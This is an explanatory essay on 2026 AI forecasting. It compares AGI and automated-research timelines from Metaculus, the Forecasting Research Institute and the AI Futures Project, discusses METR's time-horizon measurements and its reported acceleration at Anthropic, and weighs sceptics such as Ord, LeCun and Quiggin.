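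In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that can keep improving itself with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26 percent thought it already existed, 21 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 3 percent said it would never happen. The poll is small, and the 26 percent may have used a loose definition, because people still direct the research at every leading company.

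### Different events, different dates

Marcus notes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people usually use "singularity" to mean a step beyond AGI. Public discussion nevertheless often treats AGI forecasts as singularity forecasts. Most current forecasts are about events that would come before the singularity, and some cover only one kind of work.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms an expert in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicts AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming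 it arrives before 2100. The median panellist puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Half of that is 40 percent, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 percent than 50.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has much earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus itself were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of tests on a computer, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car, which explains some of the four-year difference.

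The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. It distinguishes three milestones. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is AI that can automate all white-collar work.

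| Event | Who made the forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
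| AGI | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| AI better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI able to do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

A forecast of 2028 for an Automated Coder need not conflict with one of 2050 for AGI, because a company could have an Automated Coder while AI was still poor at law or medicine. But the AI Futures Project and the expert panel do disagree about how fast AI will improve. The project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, a substantial chance of arriving more than 20 years before the panel's median date for AGI.

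A forecast can't settle such disagreements if it gives a date without defining the event. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year, grades its own past predictions. Lee reports that of last year's ten, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. This year's final prediction is "AGI 2027", and Lee objects that nobody can grade it without knowing what would count as AGI.

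### A forecast that moved twice in a year

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecasts later. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier by more than a year because new models had done better than they expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

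Their main reason was a report that METR published on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

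This is better evidence than the companies' own announcements, because outsiders examined the data. It also contradicts the idea that AI still had little effect on the pace of research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Growth in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look faster by comparison.

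The fact that the pace has doubled doesn't mean it will keep doubling. Lifland and colleagues support their date with several methods, including extrapolations of Anthropic's productivity surveys and of the share of its research that Claude leads. Most of these methods point to 2027 or 2028, but most also depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven acceleration this large by November. Such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the model, and the group is still investigating what went wrong with it.

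### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Until mid-2026, the group's forecasts relied mainly on METR's "time horizon". METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then has AI systems attempt them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that the best model's horizon rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes in about a year, just over two doublings.

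A forecaster needs a starting point, a doubling time and an end point to turn this trend into a date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person a year. The 80 percent horizon reached about 3 hours that month. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, or 667 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 9.4 times to reach a year.

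Kokotajlo and colleagues had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months. At that rate, 9.4 doublings take about 52 months and end in August 2030. At Kokotajlo's revised doubling time of four months, they take about 38 months and end in mid-2029. A small change in the estimated trend moves the date by more than a year. His previous threshold, tasks of three years, would add six to nine months. His forecast of mid-2028 is earlier than any of these dates, so meeting it from this starting point would require the doublings to get shorter.

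The choice of success rate also matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The gap is three to four doublings, or more than a year of progress at either doubling rate.

Measurements have also become unreliable for the best models. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures among the longest tasks. The upper limit of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already over 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too little data. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because skilled people have to spend weeks on each one.

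Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, so even perfect horizon measurements would leave the forecast uncertain. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but relies on programmers' estimates of their own productivity.

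### Reasons to expect later dates

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on computing, Toby Ord wrote that he expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Companies have recently improved their models by training them through trial and error and by letting them work longer on each answer. Both methods used little computing power at first, so companies could expand them very quickly. A company that uses 1 percent of its chips for a method can expand it a hundredfold without buying more chips, but once the method uses half the chips, the company can only double it. Further gains must then come from new chips or better algorithms.

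METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It said it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Ord could still be right, but Anthropic's progress through October does not support him. Other sceptics point to cost. Noahpinion describes work by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each further unit of AI progress has taken more research spending than the last.

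In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine can't plan without an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and that text can't provide one. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

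LeCun's argument is stronger against early dates for AGI than against early dates for automated AI research, because a system can do a lot of programming and testing without understanding how a cup falls off a table. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted by Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has already made much progress through persistence and wide knowledge. If Patel is right, AI could automate much of AI research using methods that LeCun considers a dead end, and the resulting systems might find the methods LeCun thinks are missing.

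The economist John Quiggin doubts that rapid progress in computing will transform everything else. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". In the review, he wrote that electronic text crossed the world in minutes but transport had barely improved. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one by steamship. He also thought no recent biotechnology was comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

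Twenty-one years later, his point about uneven progress has held up better than his account of the limits on hardware. He reported that the chip industry's plans were enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power, but by 2023 computing power per dollar had increased more than 11,000-fold. Slow progress in cars also would not prevent an intelligence explosion in software, though it is a good reason to doubt that one would quickly change daily life.

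In a second post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) argues that the outcome depends on how much demand for computing grows as its price falls. If the price halves and customers buy twice as much, their spending stays the same. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half, and if they buy one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. For decades the result has been close to the first case, and computing's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. If that continues, Quiggin expects AI to transform fields such as programming and mathematics while investors lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He currently finds this "a bit more plausible" than an AI takeover of the economy, but adds that "no one can tell for sure".

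A collapse in investment would affect every forecast that extends a recent trend, because those trends came partly from companies buying far more chips each year.

### Mistakes in both directions

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. His were more optimistic than most but still too low on two difficult tests.

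| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours (most of the expert panel) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

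Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it, but AI has also solved many lesser open problems, which few forecasters expected so soon.

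Todd says his early forecasts were off because he gave too much weight to the possibility that the faster progress since 2024 would fall back to its old rate, and because he misread test scores. On the usual curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score that has just doubled can soon become a high one. Professional AI researchers were slow to adjust as well. Zvi (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

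Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. In February 2026, *AI 2027* estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), and by August it put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. As a rough correction, Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company predicts something in six months, it should be expected in six to 18.

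Todd's results cover a short period and mostly concern tests with clear answers, where developers can most easily improve AI's performance. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Their record is a good reason to expect further surprises in programming and mathematics, but a much weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AI being able to do every job.
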